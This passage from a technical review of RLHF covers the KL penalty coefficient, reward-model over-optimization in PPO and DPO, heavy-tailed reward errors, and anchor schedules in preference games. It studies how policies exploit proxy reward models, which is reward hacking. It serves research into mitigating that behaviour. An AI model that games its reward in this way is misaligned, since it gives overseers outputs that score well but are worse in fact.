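Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, make the connection to Lagrange multipliers explicit by showing that the gap between the measured and target KL is the gradient used to update the multiplier. They then constrain the rewards instead of the KL, keeping the policy as close as possible to the initial model while each reward reaches a set level.

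Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. They used two proxy rewards. METEOR measured how closely the words matched the real reply, and a classifier checked whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score was an average of six automatic measures of text overlap and diversity, which the researchers picked because over-optimizing either reward made them fall. The researchers did not try to model human preferences, so the experiment demonstrates a method for handling over-optimization but is weak evidence about what people would think of the resulting conversations.

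To find the right levels, they first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and the gold score rose and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak a proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, they then fitted a surface to the gold score as a function of both and used the reward levels at its highest point, 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

Their best method, ξ-PPO, requires each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has a multiplier that rises while the reward is too low and falls while it is too high. The multiplier can become negative, and training then pushes the reward back down. The effective β, the weight on staying near the initial model, grows as the multipliers fall. It is therefore low at first and rises once the rewards reach their proxy points, again the reverse of annealing.

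ξ-PPO and a variant that treats the proxy points as minimum levels had the highest gold scores over five random seeds. A third version, which maximized the rewards under upper limits on both the rewards and the KL, scored lower, probably because its training was unstable. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO maintained its performance better than ordinary PPO.

The ordinary PPO runs used Ziegler and colleagues' controller, with a starting β of 0.2 and a KL target of 0.5. The experiment therefore compares two adaptive methods and doesn't show whether an adaptive β is better than a fixed one. It does suggest that a limit on each reward can work better than a limit on distance, if the developer knows fairly precisely where to set the limits. Setting them 10% too low led to a lower final gold score, and setting them 10% too high led to over-optimization.

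Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs to find the proxy points and another ten to tune the PPO baseline's reward weights. They also tried a search that adjusts the levels within a single, longer run, using occasional gold scores. It performed well, though they caution that the range of achievable levels was so small that the first guesses could have been decent by luck.

Learned multipliers also have a theoretical weakness. The usual guarantees cover the average of the policies from training, but developers deploy the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy in constrained RLHF. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a constant penalty weight that applies only when the expected safety cost exceeds its limit.

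### Coefficients in later recipes

For InstructGPT, OpenAI tried several fixed values of the KL coefficient β and asked people to rate the results. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

Other groups kept the controller. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, used it in their PPO baseline when they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on StackExchange questions and answers. *PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converters, multiplies β by exp(α(KL − KL_target)) and keeps the result within fixed bounds.

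Two other recent recipes use PID control, a standard engineering method that responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. *Pixelis* (2026), on reasoning about images, reports that PID control settles faster and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule. It also caps the accumulated error, which limits the kind of overshoot described above. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a PID controller in preference training itself. In one run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the median β was 0.13, but β ranged from 0.05 to 7.76.

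| Work | Penalty | β | KL target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | fixed | best at about 0.01 to 0.02 | none |
| Zhu and colleagues, PPO on StackExchange | adaptive | starts at 0.1 | 6 |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, PPO baseline | adaptive | starts at 0.2 | 0.5 |
| *Pixelis* | adaptive (PID) | limited to 0.001–100 | 0.15 per token |
| *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* | adaptive (PID) | 0.05 to 7.76 in one run | 0.15 |

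KL targets are no easier to compare than coefficients, because some papers set them per token and others per response. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 6 nats for a 24-token continuation, or 0.25 nats per token. A target of 0.15 nats per token is stricter, but it allows 150 nats over a 1,000-token response.

### Is an adaptive β better than a fixed one?

No published experiment appears to have compared fixed and adaptive β in preference training while holding everything else equal and using a gold reward to judge the outcome. A fair test would also have to match the final KL divergence, because a run that moved further from the reference policy might score higher or lower for that reason alone.

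The closest check is in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, which repeated its experiments with a fixed coefficient because earlier work on the same question had used a fixed β of 0.1. The main findings held, but they concern the effect of adding a lie detector to preference training, not which kind of penalty gives better responses.

Zhu and colleagues compared PPO with the controller against PPO without any KL penalty, using a 125-million-parameter model and one random seed. With the controller, the reward began to drop partway through the run. They attribute this to the policy having moved so far that the KL term came to dominate the reward. This looks like the overshoot described earlier, although one run isn't enough to establish that. Without the penalty, the final reward was higher but the KL divergence was much larger. In other runs without the controller,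 they also saw instability.

They blame the controller for some of PPO's instability. Their own algorithm uses a constant penalty coefficient and earned more reward than PPO at a similar KL divergence on StackExchange. But it also replaces PPO's loss function, so the higher reward may have little to do with the constant coefficient.

Outside preference training, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared several fixed coefficients with an adaptive one when training student models on token-by-token rewards derived from a teacher. The best fixed value differed between teacher–student pairs. That supports using a controller, which could avoid a separate sweep for each pair, but it does not show that the controller beats the best fixed value.

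*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) compared constant and adaptive coefficients for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its output varied. The two gave similar test scores, but with the constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply in the middle of training and the responses became long and repetitive.

In *Alpha-RTL* (2026), which trains a model on the hardware-design problem it is trying to solve, the controller adjusts the KL budget itself. On one circuit, it lowered the budget below the fixed baseline of 0.69 in all four seeds. The average score gain was within the noise, but scores varied about 2.6 times less between seeds. On another circuit, it raised the budget to 1.44 soon after a breakthrough, and the score settled near 12.5, while the fixed-budget run stalled at 9.86. A schedule set in advance would have had to lower the budget for the first circuit and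 raise it for the second. The paper still presents the controller as improving robustness rather than peak performance.

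## Whether the penalty changes reward over-optimization

Developers had relied on the KL penalty for several years before anyone carefully measured how well it limits reward over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did so with models from the GPT-3 family in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In their runs, the penalty only kept the policy from moving as far from the reference policy, without improving the gold reward at a given KL divergence.

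### How gold reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimization takes a very large number of gold labels, which are expensive when people supply them. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then used PPO to train policies, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

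The gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants and b measures how strongly over-optimization pulls the reward down. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the penalty.) The formula fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

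Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gain is b times d. With the invented values a = 0.6 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 4.06, or 16.4 nats, and the gain there is 1.01 standard deviations of the gold score. The shape around the peak is the same for any a and b:

| KL divergence relative to the peak | KL in the example (nats) | Gain in gold reward | Share of the peak gain |
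|---|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 4.1 | 0.86 | 85% |
| one half | 8.2 | 0.97 | 95% |
| equal | 16.4 | 1.01 | 100% |
| double | 32.9 | 0.94 | 92% |
| four times | 65.8 | 0.62 | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 121.5 | 0 | 0% |

If this curve is right, a developer doesn't need to find the peak precisely, because training to half or twice the best KL still keeps more than nine-tenths of the gain.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, while a stayed about the same. In the example, lowering b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16.4 to 54.6 nats and raises the gain at the peak from 1.01 to 1.48. More training data for the proxy also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, results were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked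 at almost the same KL.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. In one set, they varied the penalty's coefficient, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A run with a larger penalty settled at a smaller KL, so its gold reward leveled off sooner. But a run without a penalty had the same gold reward at that KL, so stopping it there would have worked just as well.

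The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, but it didn't measurably raise the gold reward. The closed-form solution predicts the higher proxy reward, because the exact optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL, and a penalty discourages changes that increase KL without raising the proxy reward. The difference in proxy reward also shows that the runs had different policies at the same KL, whereas two ideal learners would have had the same one. The match in gold reward is therefore an empirical finding that the theory doesn't guarantee and that could fail elsewhere.

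Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also noticed that PPO's limit on each update, which indirectly slows the growth of KL, seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why. They varied the penalty only between runs, so they did not test a schedule.

If the equivalence held generally, decaying β would change how fast a run reaches its peak gold reward but not how high that peak is. Real runs would then behave like the ideal learner described earlier, which reaches the same best gold reward with a well-chosen constant β as with a schedule.

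A penalty can still be more convenient than early stopping. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps. A run of twice the ideal length would reach four times the ideal KL and keep only 61% of the maximum gain. A penalty that holds the policy near the peak makes the length of the run matter less, though the developer still needs gold labels to choose the coefficient.

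Fresh reward models could raise the peak itself. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each stage. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), for a total of

d(a − b log d + b log k)

At d = 4.06 in the example, two stages would increase the gain from 1.01 to 1.72. This assumes that a and b are the same in every stage and that distances can be added across stages, neither of which was tested. The benefit comes from the new comparisons. Resetting the reference while keeping the old reward model would not reset a and b.

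### Later evidence from PPO

In experiments from 2025, policies trained to the end of a run did better with a KL penalty than without one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary proxy reward did much better with the penalty. The penalty was unnecessary after the researchers fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overestimated unfamiliar responses.

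Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. Their method, EPPO, penalizes a change in the size of the signals passing through the model's last layer. They had found that this change was unusually large in responses that exploit the reward model. They compared EPPO with ordinary PPO and with PPO plus a KL penalty, using Llama3-8B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge.

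| Test set | EPPO's wins and losses against PPO | EPPO's wins and losses against PPO with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness prompts | 76% and 7% | 59% and 11% |
| Harmlessness prompts | 78% and 10% | 46% and 21% |
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 68% and 12% | 51% and 20% |
| Reddit summaries | 66% and 13% | 57% and 18% |

PPO with the penalty was harder to beat on all four test sets, so the penalty probably helped. But early stopping could also explain this, since the run without a penalty may have trained past its peak performance.

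Changing the kind of constraint can reduce over-optimization more than changing the coefficient. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of responses the reward model saw in training. The KL-penalized policies began to over-optimize at a smaller KL, while the other method avoided it even at larger ones. How far a policy moves evidently doesn't determine whether it leaves the region where its reward model is accurate, so gold reward is not a function of KL alone. In an experiment described later, Ackermann and colleagues found that reference resets also reach a higher gold reward than a single stage of training.

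### Over-optimization in DPO

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. They tried seven values of β with DPO and with two related losses, IPO and SLiC. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, and used this in place of a gold reward.

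A smaller β led to a larger KL by the end of training. Across the seven values of β, the win rate rose with KL and then fell, and the formula from Gao and colleagues fit the results well. With a weaker constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. After that, the win rate fell while KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately, whereas the largest model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in win rate with a Gemma model on a dialogue dataset.

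A constant β does not prevent the decline, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios and not on the KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses. Suppose annotators prefer A to B half the time and B to A the other half, and C never appears in the data. Let the reference give each response a probability of one third. For every β, the loss is lowest whenever the policy makes A and B equally likely. The reference, with a KL of 0, therefore has the same loss as a policy that gives C a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, which has a KL of 0.99 nats.

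Consistent labels cause another problem. If annotators always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.13 at a gap of 20 nats and 0.02 at 40 nats, so further training still widens the gap. IPO's loss is instead lowest at a fixed gap of 1/β, or 10 nats at β = 0.1, which may be why IPO ended at lower KL values. But IPO also leaves the probabilities of responses outside the data unconstrained.

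Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with a single preference pair to see where the probability goes. Training with each of the three losses moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that never appeared in the data, and the trends were similar for β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. In the summarization runs, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward predicted the win rate well. A developer therefore can't rely on the usual training statistics to decide when to stop or change β.

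The results for small β are different in online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs during training and a judge model labels them. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories. Their gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories, with its preferences expressed as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They tried β = 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002 in runs of about 260 steps. The smallest β produced the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 compared with 357 at β = 0.1, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

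These runs probably ended on the rising side of the hump, where a stronger penalty only holds back improvement. The KL values for the two peaks were about 0.9 and 0.06, but the surviving records had been smoothed, so Raychev and colleagues do not draw a precise curve from them. The sweep suggests that β = 0.1 was too strict for runs of this length, but it does not test whether β should fall during a run.

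Over-optimization did appear in a longer run at a constant β of 0.02, with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict. The policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. With the same kind of judge, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and one with 4 billion at about step 320. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size had almost no effect on where the peak occurred, but they measured its location in KL rather than training steps, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

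The gold model's ratings may not match readers' judgments. In one setup that used a judge without reasoning, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint opened with the same line, yet the gold model rated these stories highly.

### More comparisons support a larger KL

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. Gao and colleagues had found that more data helps but had no clean formula for it. The new analysis treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With a KL budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

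σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term with K says that a small KL permits only a small gain. The term with M says that beyond a certain KL, the comparisons do not contain enough information to support a further gain.

The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data adds at most 0.69 nats (log 2), and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 6.2.

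Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference instead of training policies. They then either picked the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n) or reweighted the whole set by exp(r/β), which approximates the exact optimum of the penalized objective. The best achievable gold reward closely followed the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the square root explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. For the larger proxies, the square root fit significantly better.

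If developers keep collecting comparisons during training, this result supports loosening the anchor, but only slowly. The budgets in nats don't apply directly to PPO, however. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, partly because each update builds on the one before. Even with n = 1,000, best-of-n has a KL of only about 5.9 nats.

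### Reward errors with heavy tails

The square-root limit on the gain depends on rewards having a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead treats the proxy reward as the gold reward plus a heavy-tailed error, which means that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that some policies then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the reference.

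The construction raises the total probability of all responses with a reward above some threshold t to c/t and scales down the rest. The expected proxy reward increases by about c or more, because each of those responses has a reward above t. The table shows the resulting penalty for c = 10, first when a response sampled from the reference policy has a reward above t with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail), and then when that probability is e^(−t) (a light tail).

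| Threshold t | Probability of a response above t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the policy responds as the reference would 99.99% of the time. If the gold reward has a light tail, its average can hardly change, even though the proxy reward has risen by 10 or more. This is why Kwa and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty can leave the gold reward no better than at the start. With an unbounded heavy-tailed reward, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is also infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum, and raising β or changing its schedule would not fix that.

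The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a constant β, the reward and the KL would more likely both grow, which could still raise the gold reward. They are more worried about controllers that hold KL at a target, because training can then raise the proxy reward by making rare exploits more extreme, without increasing the KL.

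The heavy-tail assumption also seems not to hold for the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined. It can't strictly hold for any language model with a length limit, because a finite set of responses has a highest reward, though rewards could follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to very large values. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model with the Starling 7B reward model, and the scores were approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it could have missed more exploitable ones.

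Where heavy tails are a real risk, developers can bound the reward or change the penalty. Rewards from a program that awards 0 or 1 are already bounded. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses. The paper proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, capping this divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise.

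Light-tailed error is not enough to prevent over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the gold reward, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then lowering β toward zero raises the gold reward without limit. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models depend on quality. That dependence can make the covariance between proxy and gold reward negative.

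In one example, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy's error averages zero at every level of quality. The proxy is exactly right for responses with a gold reward below −1 or above 1, and has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for those in between. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large errors, so as β approaches zero, the average gold reward cannot end up above 1.

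## Annealing the penalty or moving the anchor in games

So far, we have assumed that each response has a score and that training moves probability toward higher-scoring responses. If preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no such scores exist, and preference training becomes a game between policies. In studies that compare the two ways of loosening the anchor in games, moving it has usually worked better than weakening it. Some of the reasons for this don't apply when training maximizes a single reward.

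### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three annotators rank responses A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this, because it would need rewards r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation that groups can produce such cycles to work from the 1950s. It is less clear how often they occur with language-model responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) hypothesizes that traits such as brevity or style could create them.

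Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, handles preference cycles by having two policies compete. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that an annotator prefers its response. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can raise its payoff by changing on its own. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both sides use the same policy, and no opponent beats that policy more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives each response a probability of one third. A policy that always answered A would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

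The natural way to look for this policy is self-play with mirror descent. Each update multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηq), where q is the response's win rate against the current policy and η is the step size. With η = 10 and starting probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for A, B and C, C's share grows to 0.93 after four updates because C beats A. But B beats C, so B has the largest share two updates later, and then A has the largest share again.

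The cycles also widen. Let u be the equilibrium policy. One update changes KL(u ‖ π) by

log E_π[exp(ηq)] − η/2

A policy wins half the time against itself, so the average of q under π is 1/2 and the first term is at least η/2. The distance from the equilibrium therefore never shrinks. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) notes that learning can be formally chaotic even in rock-paper-scissors.

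The average of all the policies from such a run approaches the equilibrium, but a developer would have to store and combine many language models to use it. An anchor makes the latest policy itself converge. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that "optimistic" updates, which extrapolate recent changes in the payoffs, also reach the equilibrium without an anchor, as long as some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability.

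### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, study an update with two penalties, which they call magnetic mirror descent:

π_{t+1} = the π that maximizes E_π[q_t] − α KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t)

The policy ρ is the anchor, or "magnet", and α plays the role of β. The last term limits each step. The exact solution is

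π_{t+1} ∝ (π_t ρ^{αη} exp(ηq_t))^{1/(1+αη)}

This is the combination of a fixed and a moving penalty described earlier, except that the win rates q_t change whenever the opponent does.

If the policy stops changing, it must satisfy π ∝ ρ exp(q/α), where q now holds the win rates against π itself. At a Nash equilibrium that uses every response, all the win rates equal 1/2, so exp(q/α) is the same for every response and the condition reduces to π = ρ. A fixed anchor therefore leaves a bias, because the policy can settle at such an equilibrium only if the anchor ρ already equals it.

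The update instead reaches the equilibrium of the penalized game. The KL terms make that equilibrium unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics. The table shows this equilibrium for the three-response example, where the anchor assigns the responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

| α | Probabilities of A, B and C | Best win rate an opponent can achieve |
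|---|---|---|
| ∞ (the anchor) | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 61.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.63, 0.07, 0.30 | 59.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.45, 0.13, 0.42 | 55.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.34, 0.29, 0.37 | 50.8% |
| 0 (Nash equilibrium) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 50.0% |

Sokota and colleagues prove that the distance to the penalized equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηα per update, as long as

η ≤ α/L²

Here L measures how quickly the payoffs change as the policies change. With L = 1 and the largest permitted step, reducing the distance tenfold takes 59 updates at α = 0.2 and about 5,800 at α = 0.02. Weakening the anchor therefore reduces the bias but requires smaller steps and many more of them, and at α = 0 the guarantee no longer holds.

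### Lowering α or moving the anchor

To reach the game's own equilibrium, one can lower α toward zero or move the anchor along with the policy. In the example, using the solution at α = 0.1 as the new anchor and solving the game again at the same α gives 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54, and the best opponent wins 54.3% of the time. With a fixed reward, the two rounds would give the same result as a single round at α = 0.05. They don't here, because the win rates change between rounds.

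Moving the anchor also helps more as the policy gets closer to the equilibrium. There, each round at α = 0.1 removes about 28% of the remaining distance, so two rounds roughly halve it. With a fixed anchor, halving the distance requires halving α, which halves the permitted step size.

Sokota and colleagues compared the two approaches on four small games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, on a 2×2 board. The program computed the value of every action exactly, so there was no sampling noise. In the moving-anchor runs, the anchor trailed the policy according to

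ρ_{t+1} ∝ ρ_t^{0.95} π_{t+1}^{0.05}

with α = 1 and η = 0.1 throughout. At a trailing rate of 0.05, a policy's influence on the anchor halves about every 14 updates. In the annealed runs, the anchor stayed fixed while α and η both fell in proportion to 1/√t, with constants that varied by game.

Both approaches reduced exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could gain. Sokota and colleagues conclude that moving the anchor may converge much faster. But in Kuhn poker, the annealed runs reduced both the penalty strength α and the step size η from 1 to 0.01 by update 10,000, while the moving-anchor runs still had a step size of 0.1. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a weaker penalty from that of smaller steps. It does show that training with a moving anchor can keep a strong penalty and large steps to the end, which the stability condition makes difficult with annealing.

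In a related setting, *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (2022) proves that a form of annealed training reaches the original game's equilibrium if the penalty falls logarithmically. That is extremely slow. A penalty of 1/log t, for example, takes until step 10²⁰ to fall to a tenth of its value at step 100.

### Annealing with sampled gradients

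Language-model training has to estimate gradients from samples. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested annealing with sampled gradients in Kuhn poker, where exploitability can still be measured exactly. They used PPO and lowered α linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, with four runs per setting. Exploitability fell steadily at first, then rose and eventually diverged as α became small. Lowering the learning rate to zero at the same time slowed training but did not prevent the late divergence.

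Yu and colleagues point to the stability condition, which they write as α ≥ μηL², where μ describes the distance measure and equals 1 in the version above. If α falls while η stays the same, training must eventually violate this condition. That fits the runs with a constant learning rate. It doesn't fully explain the runs that lowered both α and η linearly, because their ratio of α to η stays at least as high as at the start. Sampling noise is a likely cause in those runs, since a weak penalty does little to pull the policy back after a bad update.

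They call annealing "inherently unstable in the stochastic setting", which seems too strong. Sokota and colleagues also annealed with sampled gradients when they trained neural networks on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Dark Hex, and exploitability was lower after 10 million steps than after 1 million. But their schedule stopped at α = 0.05, fifty times the final value in the Kuhn poker test. Annealing may be safe if it stops early enough.

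NashPG trains both players with a constant α for a fixed number of updates, then resets the anchors to their current policies. Yu and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version that solves each round exactly, every round brings the policies closer to an equilibrium and they eventually reach one, if some equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability. This guarantee doesn't extend to the practical algorithm, because it stops each round early and measures KL differently.

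In Kuhn and Leduc poker, NashPG performed poorly when α was very small or very large. With a small α, noise disrupted training. A large α made NashPG's progress slow but stable, whereas in magnetic mirror descent, which keeps its anchor fixed, a large α left the policy far from the equilibrium. In larger games, Yu and colleagues set α to 0.2 and played NashPG against magnetic mirror descent. NashPG had an average payoff of +0.111 in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, but its leads in Liar's Dice (+0.008) and Battleship (+0.004) were within one standard deviation of zero.

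### Magnetic Preference Optimization

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies anchor resets to language models. The reward is the probability, estimated by a preference model, that the policy's response is preferred to an opponent's. The objective penalizes KL divergence from the anchor and from the latest policy. After a fixed number of updates, the current policy replaces both the anchor and the opponent.

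Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of penalized equilibria converges to the equilibrium of the original game. Training approaches each penalized equilibrium at a geometric rate, but the theorem gives no rate for the sequence as a whole. It also covers a version in which both players keep learning. In the implementation, the opponent stays frozen between resets. If training solved such a round exactly, the result would be

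π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(q_k/α)

where q_k holds the win rates against the frozen opponent. This is plain mirror descent with a step size of 1/α, the update that spirals outward in the three-response example. Training that stops short of the exact solution may behave better, and a few rounds may be too few for cycles to appear, but the proof doesn't cover the algorithm as implemented.

The main experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to give safer answers, using three rounds of training and α = 0.2. A separate cost model scored the responses, with lower scores for safer ones, and GPT-4o compared them with the supervised fine-tuned model's responses.

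| Model | Cost on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost on HH-Harmless prompts | Wins against the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| After round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% |
| After round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% |
| After round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% |

The run without self-play did far worse, but that could be because the policy never faced a stronger opponent. Another test isolated the anchor by keeping it fixed throughout training, and also did clearly worse. Resets loosen the tie to the original model as well as moving the anchor, so a fixed anchor with a smaller α might have closed some of the gap. A comparison at equal KL from the initial model would help settle this.

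Llama-3-8B showed little sign of lost abilities after Wang and colleagues trained it on general instructions for four rounds. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, though its score on one of them, a test of multistep reasoning, fell from 42.3 to 40.9.

### Keeping the original anchor as well

Tiapkin and colleagues keep a fixed penalty toward the reference model, with weight β, to limit drift. They add a second penalty toward a recent policy, with weight β_target, for stability. Each round of their proximal-point method solves the preference game with both penalties. They aim for the equilibrium of the game with only the β penalty, so they deliberately accept the bias that penalty introduces.

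Without the second penalty, their convergence proof for self-play with neural networks requires β to be above a threshold. They don't know whether real training needs this condition, though small values of β did cause uneven progress in their experiments. With the second penalty, the proof works for any β up to 1. After k rounds, the KL divergence from the target equilibrium to the policy is at most

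(1 + β/(2β_target))^{−k} KL_0 + 2ε/β²

where KL_0 is the initial divergence and ε measures how inaccurately training solves each round. A weak proximal penalty makes the first term shrink faster, but it also makes the problem within each round harder.

| β_target | Rounds to reduce the first term tenfold | Total penalty weight within a round |
|---|---|---|
| 10β | 48 | 11β |
| β | 6 | 2β |
| 0.1β | 2 | 1.1β |

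The choice therefore depends on how much work each round takes. Lowering β also increases the second term, from 200ε at β = 0.1 to 20,000ε at β = 0.01, so a weaker fixed anchor requires much more accurate training.

The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the resets with an anchor whose weights are a moving average of the policy's weights. In a synthetic game with cyclic preferences, it came closer to the equilibrium than four other methods, including an online version of DPO, which diverged.

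Tiapkin and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B with a small judge model and compared the results using a larger one. Nash Prox beat online DPO in 53.4% of comparisons and online IPO in 56.3% (±1.7 points for each). Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in having a second, moving anchor, so its win over online IPO is fairly direct evidence that a moving anchor can help alongside a fixed one. Online DPO, which assumes that each response has a single score, also beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, so cyclic preferences apparently mattered much less here than in the synthetic game.

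### What changes with a single reward

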